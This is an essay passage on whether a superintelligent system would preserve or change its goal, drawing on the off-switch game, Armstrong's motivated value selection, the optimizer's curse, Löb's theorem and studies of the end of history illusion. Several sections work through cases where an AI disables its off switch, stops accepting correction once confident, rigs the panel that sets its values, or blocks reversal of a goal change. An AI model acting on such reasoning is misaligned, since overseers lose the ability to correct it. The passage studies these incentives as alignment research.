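### Why uncertainty makes correction welcome

As long as a system is unsure what people want, it has a reason to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. The action it is considering is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or press its off switch.

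Suppose that the hospital system is considering replacing its night nurses with machines. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −5, because patients would miss the nurses more than they gained from the machines. Suppose also that the human in charge knows which is true, and presses the switch only if the plan is bad:

- Acts at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4
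- Switches itself off: 0
- Waits: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The system waits and gains 2, the harm it avoids when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Waiting helps only if her decision carries information about U. If lightning were as likely to trip the switch when the plan was good as when it was bad, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

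People make mistakes, so suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 2 × e, or 6 − 8e, and it beats acting at once only if e is below 25 per cent. If the system studies patients until it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.25 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.75e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 2.6 per cent. If the system becomes certain, it gains nothing by waiting and loses something if there is any chance that the human will be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has very poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

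In their own model, the human makes mistakes less often when more is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate e, and a bell curve describes the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls those assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

The robot's incentives also depend on what it and the human can each see. A robot that knew exactly what people value might still lack some fact that the human has, which would give it a reason to keep the off switch. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when each player sees only part of the situation, the robot can also have new incentives to disable the switch. For example, a doctor might see an alarm and sensibly decide to stop a treatment. If the system knows that the alarm is faulty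 but can't prove it to her in time, it would serve her better by not giving her the choice.

A superintelligence would presumably learn what people value faster and better than any earlier system, and the arithmetic suggests that it would defer to them less as it learned. That may be harmless if its confidence is justified. But if its model of people contains a mistake that more evidence doesn't expose, it could become certain of something false and stop accepting correction at about the same time. The robot in the game also never doubts that it should maximise the human's utility. It lets her correct its beliefs about what she wants, but it would have the usual reasons to resist if she tried to give it a different goal.

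### An agent that influences what it learns

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to influence what they teach it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between following the values an agent has now and learning the ones it will have later. This conflict can lead the agent to manipulate the process that selects its values.

Suppose that the hospital system will ask a panel whether people most want long lives or lives they run themselves, and thinks the two answers equally likely. It could achieve 9 if the answer is long lives, and only 5 if it is the other, because independent people are harder to help. Pursuing something people don't want is worth 0 to them. It can ask the panel a fair question, or a leading one that is sure to get the answer "long lives". The result depends on how it treats the answer:

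| How the system treats the panel's answer | Fair question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| As setting the goal by which it will score its success | 7 | 9 |
| As evidence of what people already want | 7 | 4.5 |

The first system asks the leading question, for much the same reason that the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues installs an easier utility function. The second system gains nothing from a rigged answer, because it knows the answer is rigged. It would still have to guess what people want, and half the time it would work to extend the lives of people who would rather run their own affairs. So it asks fairly, as long as it can tell a fair question from a leading one. A system that poorly understands how people answer questions could mislead itself without any motive to do so.

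Armstrong's remedy for the first kind of system is to make it indifferent to which values it ends up with. In the example, designers could add 4 points whenever the panel chooses independence, so that either answer is worth 9. The system would then have no reason to lead the panel, to stop anybody else from leading it, or to use resources to make the question clearer.

### Hard cases

In the example of Tom and the birthday present, learning about a goal is clearly different from replacing it, because Clara's father already has tastes that don't depend on what Tom does. But suppose her father would like anything if Tom praised it enough. Tom could buy the cheapest cufflinks in the shop, spend an evening talking them up, and achieve the goal as Clara stated it, because her father would like his present. She probably meant the tastes he had before Tom started talking, but she didn't say so.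 A system with great influence over people could likewise make them easy to satisfy and report that they were flourishing. Its designers could tell it to go by what people would want if it left them alone, but a system that runs the hospitals and advises the governments has no obvious way to tell what that would be.

"Like" is also ambiguous. The father might be delighted when he unwraps a box of chocolates and regret it a month later, or groan at a set of language tapes and be grateful for them within a year. If Tom decides that "like" means being grateful within a year, he hasn't learned a new fact about the father, and he hasn't clearly given up the goal Clara gave him. His earlier self had never thought about the difference, so asking what that self would have approved doesn't settle the matter. Petersen's specificationism describes this kind of case better than a fixed U with an unknown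 θ does, because U itself was unfinished.

Once Tom has settled on aiming for his father's gratitude within a year, he may even choose the gym membership. He reasons that his father will hate it at first but be glad of it when he can climb stairs again. Earlier, the same present showed a change of goal, so nobody could tell from the present alone whether Tom has refined his goal or replaced it. They would have to know what would change his mind. If he would return the membership on learning that his father would never be glad of it, he is still trying to please him. If he would keep it anyway, he has started to want something else. An overseer could try the same test on a hospital system that had begun to make exercise compulsory, provided that the system didn't know it was a test.

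A series of refinements can also change a goal more than any single refinement would. A system might first measure flourishing by health, then give weight to freedom, then decide that freedom requires people to make serious mistakes, and finally close the hospitals that rescue them from those mistakes. Each version might approve of the next, even though the first would have strongly opposed the last. Whether this counts against the last version depends on whether the system learned something at each step or merely got used to the step before. The system might find this as hard to judge as its makers would.

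In some cases, further evidence would not help the system interpret its goal. Suppose people begin to make working copies of their minds on computers, and the system has to decide whether the copies are among the people whose flourishing it wants. It may know everything about how the copies work and what they report, and its designers may have disagreed about the question or never considered it. With the same words in its goal file, it might include the copies and give them most of the world's electricity, or exclude them and switch them off to save power for the hospitals.

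## Why the effect of a goal change is hard to predict

A system that wants people to flourish and is considering a different goal has to estimate one number:

D = E[U | the successor pursues the new goal] − E[U | the successor keeps the old goal]

U is the system's present utility function and E denotes expected value. If D is above zero, the change serves the present goal. Both terms use the same U, so the new goal matters only through what it would lead the successor to do.

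Suppose the hospital system is thinking of widening its goal from "people flourish" to "all sentient beings flourish". It scores the world from 0 to 100 by how well people are doing, and expects 80 if it keeps its goal. The wider goal would probably make no difference to people. There is a 10 per cent chance that it would raise their score to 90, because a world that treats animals gently would treat people more gently too. There is also a chance q that the successor would move people off most of the land to make room for wildlife, which would leave them at 30. Then

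D = 0.10 × 10 − q × 50 = 1 − 50q

and the change is worth making only if q is below 2 per cent. The decision depends on whether the chance of one far-fetched scenario is nearer 1 per cent or 3 per cent, and the system has to judge this for a successor that may be much cleverer than it is.

### A successor cleverer than its maker

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about something like a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell wrote back, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes this letter and uses the chess program Deep Blue to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers built a program that played better than they did,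 they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Imagine a second program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move by Deep Blue makes her think she missed something, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to AI. As a system gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

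This helps with only one of the two terms in D. If the system keeps its goal and becomes more capable, it can't foresee its later actions, but it can expect them to score well by U because it will still be aiming at U. If it adopts another goal, it can expect its successor to do well by the new goal, but it may learn little from that about how the successor will score by U. Similarly, knowing that Deep Blue will win doesn't help a spectator who cares only about how many pawns will be left on the board.

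So the system has to work out how the two goals relate. If both require the same things, such as a stable climate and an end to wars, the successor's intelligence helps people even when its actions are surprising. If the goals compete for land or energy, a more intelligent successor is worse for people, because it will find uses for those resources that nobody had thought of.

To predict what a successor would do over a century by running it, the system would have to supply everything the successor would see in that century, including how people reacted to it. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A superintelligence has more time and better tools, but it would still need to know what the successor would see. Arbital concludes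 that an agent has to approve a successor's design without knowing its exact observations, thoughts or actions. The exception is a world so simple and closed that the best play is already known, as in noughts and crosses.

### Small differences between goals

A system might hope to avoid these problems by changing its goal only slightly. Whether this works depends on where the difference is small.

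Suppose that U and the new function V never differ by more than ε on any outcome at all. Let a be the best outcome by U, and b the best by V, which the successor will choose. Then

U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

so the change costs at most 2ε, however powerful the successor is. But a system can usually compare two goals only on outcomes it can imagine or has already seen, and two functions that agree closely on those may be far apart elsewhere.

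Let x be the amount of compulsory health care that the hospital system imposes on people. Under its present goal, this is worth x − x²/100, because each new measure improves health but also interferes with people's lives, and the interference adds up. Under a proposed new goal that counts only the health, it is worth x. If the system is too weak to impose more than 10, it will impose 10 under either goal, and the scores are close, at 9 and 10. Its behaviour is the same under both goals for any limit up to 50, so a test of the new goal on a system this weak would find no difference. With a limit of 200, the system would stop at 50 under the present goal, for a score of 25. Under the new goal it would go on to 200, which scores −200 by the present goal.

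Great power can also expose faults in the goal the system already has. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader asked how anyone knows that human goodness "scales". The reader suggested that perhaps our idea of what is good makes sense only near our present level of capability, and would produce something monstrous if a vastly more capable being put it into practice. A calculation that uses U to score both futures won't reveal a fault in U itself.

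### Effects that never stop

The expected values in D cover everything that happens after the change, however far in the future. The philosopher James Lenman argued that this is a problem even for ordinary actions. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that actions that affect who comes into existence typically have massive effects that we cannot know, and that many trivial-looking actions help cause such actions. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

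Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. Doing so delays other people by a few seconds. If any of them conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child, who will live a different life and have different descendants. Each generation has more of these effects than the last. Much of their total cancels out, but the net difference still tends to grow as the effects become more numerous. Suppose there are n effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Their sum is typically about 0.8 × √n in size, so 100 effects leave a net difference of about 8, and 10,000 leave about 80. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

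This unpredictability is less of a problem for an agent that maximises expected utility. Helping the old lady might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the kerb. There is no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the two possibilities get equal weight in the calculation and cancel out.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart, and that this principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book either is or isn't red, or a much smaller one, because there are many colours. Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. We readily give a coin even odds, and medical trials depend on similar reasoning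 when they start from a "flat" set of prior probabilities. Each story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator has an exact counterpart in which not helping her does.

Greaves is more troubled by a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness. For example, charity evaluators recommend funding bed nets because the nets save children from malaria. Saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes the world better and that it makes it worse. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no grounds for assuming that they cancel out.

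Some effects of a goal change involve only simple cluelessness. An edit might delay an ambulance by a second and so change who is later born, but the system can ignore effects like this. Other effects involve complex cluelessness, such as whether concern for animals would lead a successor to restrict cities over the next ten thousand years, because there are reasons on each side. Simon Friederich uses David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation to explain what makes some cluelessness complex. A cause is insensitive if its effect would have followed even in somewhat different circumstances. If a storm depends on one flap of a butterfly's wings, the flap is a very sensitive cause. A capable agent that wants a storm is an insensitive cause, since it will try something else if its first plan fails. A successor, unlike a delayed ambulance, would keep pushing in the same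 direction in this way. The effects of a goal change that are easiest to foresee, and that matter most, are probably those the successor would bring about on purpose.

Greaves considers the proposal that an agent should use a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't single one out. Suppose a goal change is worth +20 if it goes well and −10 if it goes badly, and the evidence allows any probability of success from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected value is then between −4 and +8. A liberal rule permits any option unless another is better on every probability in the set, so it permits both changing the goal and keeping it. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other is better on any probability in the set, so it permits neither, although the system has to do one or the other. In Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness*, a liberal rule casts doubt on charities' priority rankings because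 it doesn't rank options whose indirect effects are so uncertain. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for predicting that a clueless system would keep its goal.

### From "cannot foresee" to "will not change"

A system that can't foresee the effect of a goal change may still make it. Suppose that the effect is equally likely to be +20 or −10. The expected value of the change is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = +5, so a system that had to decide immediately would make it without knowing whether it would help or harm people. Uncertainty is a reason against a change only if the average effect is bad or the system gains something by waiting.

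As Bostrom argued, most goal changes probably have a bad effect on average. But his argument relies on what the system knows about agents and their goals, and it is weaker for changes the system has singled out because they look promising.

Waiting is valuable when the system can learn something first. If a study that costs 1 would reveal whether the change is good, the system can make the change when it is worth +20 and drop it otherwise:

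0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = +9

That is better than +5, so it studies first. It would also study first if the change were equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. Changing at once would then be worth −5 on average and keeping the goal 0, but studying first would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = +4.

Studying first is so valuable here because the system can still change its goal later, but probably can't reverse the change once made. If it could undo a bad change at a loss of 1, before any harm was done, trying the change would be worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−1) = +9.5, slightly more than studying first. But the successor would have its own reasons to prevent the reversal. For example, once the hedonistic chess agent of Everitt and colleagues has installed its easier utility function, its only remaining task is to stop anyone from restoring the old one.

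*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that takes its title from Lenman's paper, defends acting on expected value even when we can't foresee most of the consequences. It also argues that astronomical stakes are a reason at least to try to investigate the long-term effects. Even a long and expensive study seems worthwhile for a decision that could shape the rest of history.

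Still, the value of waiting has limits. In the first example, the system stops studying if the loss from waiting reaches 5, as it might if people were dying of something that the changed system would cure. An unreliable study is also worth less. If it gives the right answer with probability r, studying is worth 15r − 6, which is better than changing immediately only if r is above about 73 per cent. Some facts about a successor may also be impossible to learn until it exists and has real power, like the behaviour of the health-care system beyond a limit of 50.

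The study also recommends the change half the time. An agent that waits for better information is committed to acting on it when it comes, so this is a reason to expect a friendly superintelligence to change its goal late and carefully, if at all.

### The optimizer's curse

A system that looks for a better goal will compare many candidates and pick the one with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen this way should be worth less than its estimate on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. Estimates contain errors, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable.

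The encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three options are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected some of the other figures in their paper after discovering an error in their simulation. The correction did not change their finding that the disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart.

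Suppose that keeping the present goal is worth 100 and that the system has thought of twenty new goals. Judged by the present goal, their true values average 90 with a standard deviation of 5. The system's estimates of these values have errors with a standard deviation of 10, so the estimates themselves have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. The highest of twenty such estimates is usually about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, at about 111. Only a fifth of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences, because 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so the goal that looks best is really worth about 90 + 0.2 × 21, or 94. A system that took its estimates at face value would expect to gain 11 by changing its goal, but would lose about 6.

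The disappointment grows as the search widens. With a thousand candidates, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 126 but is really worth about 97, so the disappointment is 29 instead of 17. A superintelligence could think of far more than a thousand candidates.

The remedy is to correct each estimate before comparing it with anything. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The method treats the candidates as members of a population and pulls each estimate towards the population's average. In the example, the corrected value is 90 + 0.2 × (estimate − 90), so a new goal looks better than the old one only if its raw estimate is above 140. The chance that any of the twenty candidates has an estimate that high is about one in 13,000.

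The system would then almost always keep its goal, even though the chance that at least one of the twenty candidates is really worth more than 100 is about 37 per cent, because it can't reliably identify such a candidate. If better forecasts reduced the standard deviation of its errors from 10 to 2, it would find a candidate worth adopting about 27 per cent of the time, so in this example greater foresight makes a change of goal more likely.

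The correction also depends on knowing the average and spread of the candidates' true values. A company choosing between oil wells can look up how earlier wells turned out, but there is no such record for superintelligences that have changed their goals. The system would have to estimate the average and spread from theory. If it assumed an average of 99 when the true average was 90, it would correct its estimates too little and change its goal too readily.

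### Keeping a goal also takes foresight

The second term in D is an estimate too, because a system that keeps its goal will probably go on rewriting itself, and any rewrite might damage the goal by accident. Suppose that it makes the billion modifications Yudkowsky had in mind, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then

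1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. To bring the total down to 1 per cent, the system would need a risk of about one in a hundred billion for each modification. If the errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower, but a single fault in the method it uses to check its changes could then spoil a great many of them at once.

A system that can't reach that level of confidence could make fewer changes, but it might not want to. A reader of *Closest stable alternative preferences* observed that an agent may be unable to tell whether a self-modification will succeed, and that the modification may still have high expected utility despite some risk to the agent's preferences.

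Suppose each upgrade makes the system 10 per cent better at achieving its goal but has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, which would make the outcome worth nothing. If the outcome is initially worth 100, the first upgrade raises its expected value to 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so the system accepts it. It accepts each later upgrade for the same reason. After ten upgrades, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the goal has survived, in which case the outcome is worth about 259, so the expected value is about 155. Each upgrade raised the expected value by the standards of the original goal, but there is now about a 40 per cent chance that the system no longer has that goal.

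If there were no limit on how much it could gain, the system would keep upgrading until it had almost certainly lost its goal. A goal like human flourishing may have a limit, since people can live only so well. If no outcome is worth more than 200, the system stops after seven upgrades, having accepted a 30 per cent chance of losing its goal. A system that begins close to the limit has little to gain and would accept hardly any risk. A system that judges by its present goal therefore has a reason to protect that goal only until further protection would give up more value than it preserves.

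### Why proof does not easily help

Requiring a proof before every rewrite, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, might not remove the risk. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky specified that the guarantee should cover the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not their external consequences. This fits Vinge's observation, since a system can't prove things about actions it can't foresee but might be able to prove which criterion a successor would use to choose them. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning, called Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes Vingean reflection as one part of ensuring that the result of an intelligence explosion is aligned with human interests.

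Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff ran into a logical obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will do only what T proves to be safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
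3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

To use the second step, the agent must prove it in the theory T. For every statement φ, it needs a proof in T that if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. Under this theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T can already prove φ itself. For example, if T could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. Similarly, the agent can rely on the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could already have proved this without relying on the successor. The agent therefore can't trust the successor's proofs in general, as it would need to if it can't foresee them.

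The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a strong theory can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor will have the same difficulty, so its own successor will have to use an even weaker theory. A system planning a billion modifications would lose some of its reasoning power with each one.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a possible way around Löb's obstacle. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it builds successors that have it too. According to the paper, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that this property tiles. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of what it calls updateless decision theory.

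An agent that is 99.9999 per cent sure of its successor's reasoning doesn't have to prove that the reasoning is always right. But each modification then carries a one-in-a-million risk, which makes failure practically certain over a billion modifications unless the risks overlap heavily. Even a perfect proof that the successor has the same utility function wouldn't show that people will do well under it, so the agent would still have to forecast how they would fare.

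### Agents that are almost rational

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always chooses the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens if the agent sometimes chooses an option that is only close to the best.

They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its expected future utility is never more than ε below the best it could get. They keep the earlier model's utility of 0 to 1 per step and its discount factor γ. Their main theorem is that by step t, an agent that was an ε-optimizer at the start may have become so much worse that it loses up to

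min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

of the utility still available from then on. The second term is all the utility there is, or 10 with γ at 0.9. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.26 at the tenth and 2.1 at the thirtieth. From the forty-fifth step onwards it is the full 10. With γ at 0.99, the same ε takes almost 700 steps to do its worst.

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. From the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ. If that is less than ε, an agent that tolerates errors of size ε may install the successor that will cause the loss. It accepts the modification because the discounted loss looks negligible. It doesn't want the loss to happen, and it needn't have been tempted by an easier goal. By the time the loss occurs, the agent making the decisions may be a very bad one.

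Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous. If the agent always picks the option it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, Tětek and colleagues prove that it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), a limit that doesn't grow with time. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2 out of 10. If its utility function is right but its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The loss from discounting the future too steeply also doesn't grow with time. In all these cases the agent refuses any modification that looks worse to it, and because its judgments are nearly correct, it refuses almost every modification that would do serious harm.

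A friendly system could therefore be slightly wrong about what people want, or about how the world works, without drifting further and further from them. It would be in more danger if it chose carelessly among options it understood. A system that took the best of twenty noisy estimates at face value would make that kind of mistake, because it already had the information it needed to correct them.

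These results describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. Their model lets the agent make any modification at any time and gives people no way to correct it. It also puts a fixed limit on the agent's errors, whereas a more realistic model might make large errors rare. By its own discounted measure, the agent never loses more than ε. The deterioration matters if the designers cared about the distant future all along and added the discount only because planning that far ahead takes too much computation. That might well be true of designers building a system to look after people for centuries.

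An agent that knew it was prone to such errors might be more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, and point out that the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. The agent could refuse any change that didn't look better by some safety margin, but to set that margin, it would have to know how wrong its forecasts about its future selves usually are.

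## How well people foresee changes in their own values

People's values change over a lifetime without anyone editing a file, and psychologists have asked thousands of people to forecast the result. Their errors give some idea of how badly an intelligent agent can misjudge its future self, though the forecasts cover several different things. Suppose a doctor gives up hospital work to run a vineyard. She could be wrong about:

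- **What she will value.** She expects to go on caring about medicine as much as she does now, and within ten years she hardly thinks about it.
- **How she will feel.** She comes to care about wine as she expected, but enjoys her days less than she thought she would.
- **What she will do.** She is sure that she would go back to the hospital if the vineyard failed, and when it fails she borrows money to replant.

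When a system is deciding whether to change its goal, what its successor will do matters most. The successor's feelings matter only if the system's present goal includes them. Most of the evidence about people, however, concerns values and feelings.

### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the last ten. If 30-year-olds foresee their future well, the change they predict should match the change 40-year-olds report having gone through since they were 30.

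For their study of values, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, mostly women, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. They then rated the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. The researchers averaged the sizes of the ten differences, ignoring their direction.

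People expected their values to change much less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the previous one. In a regression that allowed for age, the coefficient for this gap was −0.46, compared with −0.14 for personality traits and −0.19 for preferences such as a favourite food. The gap in values persisted among the oldest participants, though it was smaller, at −0.34. Quoidbach and his co-authors suggest that people like themselves as they are and are reluctant to think that they will change. They also suggest that people find a changed self hard to imagine and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

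The gap could instead come from bad memory, if people exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers checked this against a survey that had tested 3,808 American adults twice, about nine years apart. They used a measure of agreement on which 1 would mean no change. It was 0.52 for actual change in the survey, and 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for expected change among the researchers' own participants. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but expect too little, although the comparison was between different people who had taken different tests. The researchers made no such check for values. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change.

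*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains a statistical problem that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found. Suppose a man rates success at 5 and thinks that in ten years he is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7. Asked for one number, he sensibly answers 5. The researcher compares this with his current rating and records a forecast of no change, although the man expects to move 2 points in one direction or the other. An older man who has already moved from 5 to 7 reports a change of 2 points. The two answers differ even though the younger man's forecast was perfect. According to the post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data where they could, and the illusion largely disappeared.

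One way around this problem is to ask people directly how much they will change. Quoidbach and his co-authors asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and still found a gap between reported and predicted change. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked 82 British students and 135 Chinese students in Macau directly about changes in their values. On a scale from 1 to 7, British students averaged 5.10 for the last ten years and 3.83 for the next ten. Chinese students showed no illusion, averaging 4.68 and 4.67.

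The same students also rated ten values one at a time:

| Average change per value | Remembered, last ten years | Expected, next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |

On this measure, both groups expected the same amount of future change but differed in how much past change they remembered. Guo and Spina think the Chinese students saw less past change because the past feels closer to them. Most of these students were about 20, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at ten, and it isn't surprising that they remembered a large change. According to The Psychologist, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura also found cultural differences in the illusion among around 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans.

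### Following the same people

Comparing forecasts with memories can't show whether the forecasts came true. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American college students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. At the start, the students rated their personality and values and forecast their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their original ratings.

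Averaged over all the measures, the students expected 0.72 standard deviations less change than took place, and remembered 0.51 less. The 2013 study had measured the gap between forecast and memory, which was only 0.18 for these students. If this holds more widely, the 2013 method understated how much people underestimate future change, because they underestimate past change too.

The students mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. In the year-long study, those whose personality ratings fell dropped by an average of 12.25 points on a 100-point scale, after forecasting a rise of 3.62. Those whose ratings rose gained 13.07, after forecasting a rise of 7.73. Values showed the same pattern, but there "worse" means only that a student rated most of the values as less important than before, so someone who stopped caring about power would count as having declined.

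Noise may account for part of the shortfall. Suppose a woman's values never change, but each time she answers a questionnaire her ratings are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Two answers given a year apart will then differ by about 1.13 on average (√2 × 0.80). If she correctly forecasts no change, the study will count her as having underestimated change. Molouki and colleagues used two personality tests. A separate group took each test twice in two weeks and answered the longer one more consistently. The longer test was also the only measure on which the students did not clearly underestimate change. This is consistent with noise contributing to the shortfall, but a single exception can't show how much.

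People can misread a change in their values even after it has happened. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* describes a 13-year study of what people wanted in a partner. The participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less. They may have grown used to a higher standard of living without noticing that it had affected what they wanted, or been unwilling to admit the change.

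People also underestimate how much personality changes in general, not just in their own future. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated personality traits as changing less between the ages of 15 and 90 than almost everything else they were asked about. Data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, income or self-esteem, and often more. But people are sometimes right to expect little change. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further change, which roughly matches the usual course of those traits.

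### Feelings, tastes and actions

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how their life is going, and it can change while their values stay the same. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey in which 2,390 American adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and forecast their rating in ten years. The same adults rated their lives again about nine years later. Of these, 36 per cent had forecast too little change, 26 per cent too much, and 38 per cent the right amount. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people do not have the illusion.

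Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared average life satisfaction to the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper, which barely changes even though every lift is going up or down. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that the direction of change also matters. They confirmed that people expected their life satisfaction to change by 0.82 points on average, and that it actually changed by 0.97. But people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

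Both descriptions of the data are correct, but the direction of a change matters more for a decision. If a system knew that its successor would treat people very differently, but not whether it would treat them better or worse, it could not tell whether to build that successor.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, two of the researchers who described the end of history illusion, had earlier studied how people forecast their emotions. People usually know whether an event will please or upset them, but they overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, an error Wilson and Gilbert called the impact bias. People think about the event and forget the rest of their lives, and they don't foresee how soon they will come to terms with a loss. The doctor may dread missing her colleagues, stop missing them by spring, and be surprised years later to find that medicine bores her.

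The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave a formula for another error in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let s′ be the state a person is in now, s the state she will be in later, and u(c, s) the utility that a choice c will really have for her then. She predicts

(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

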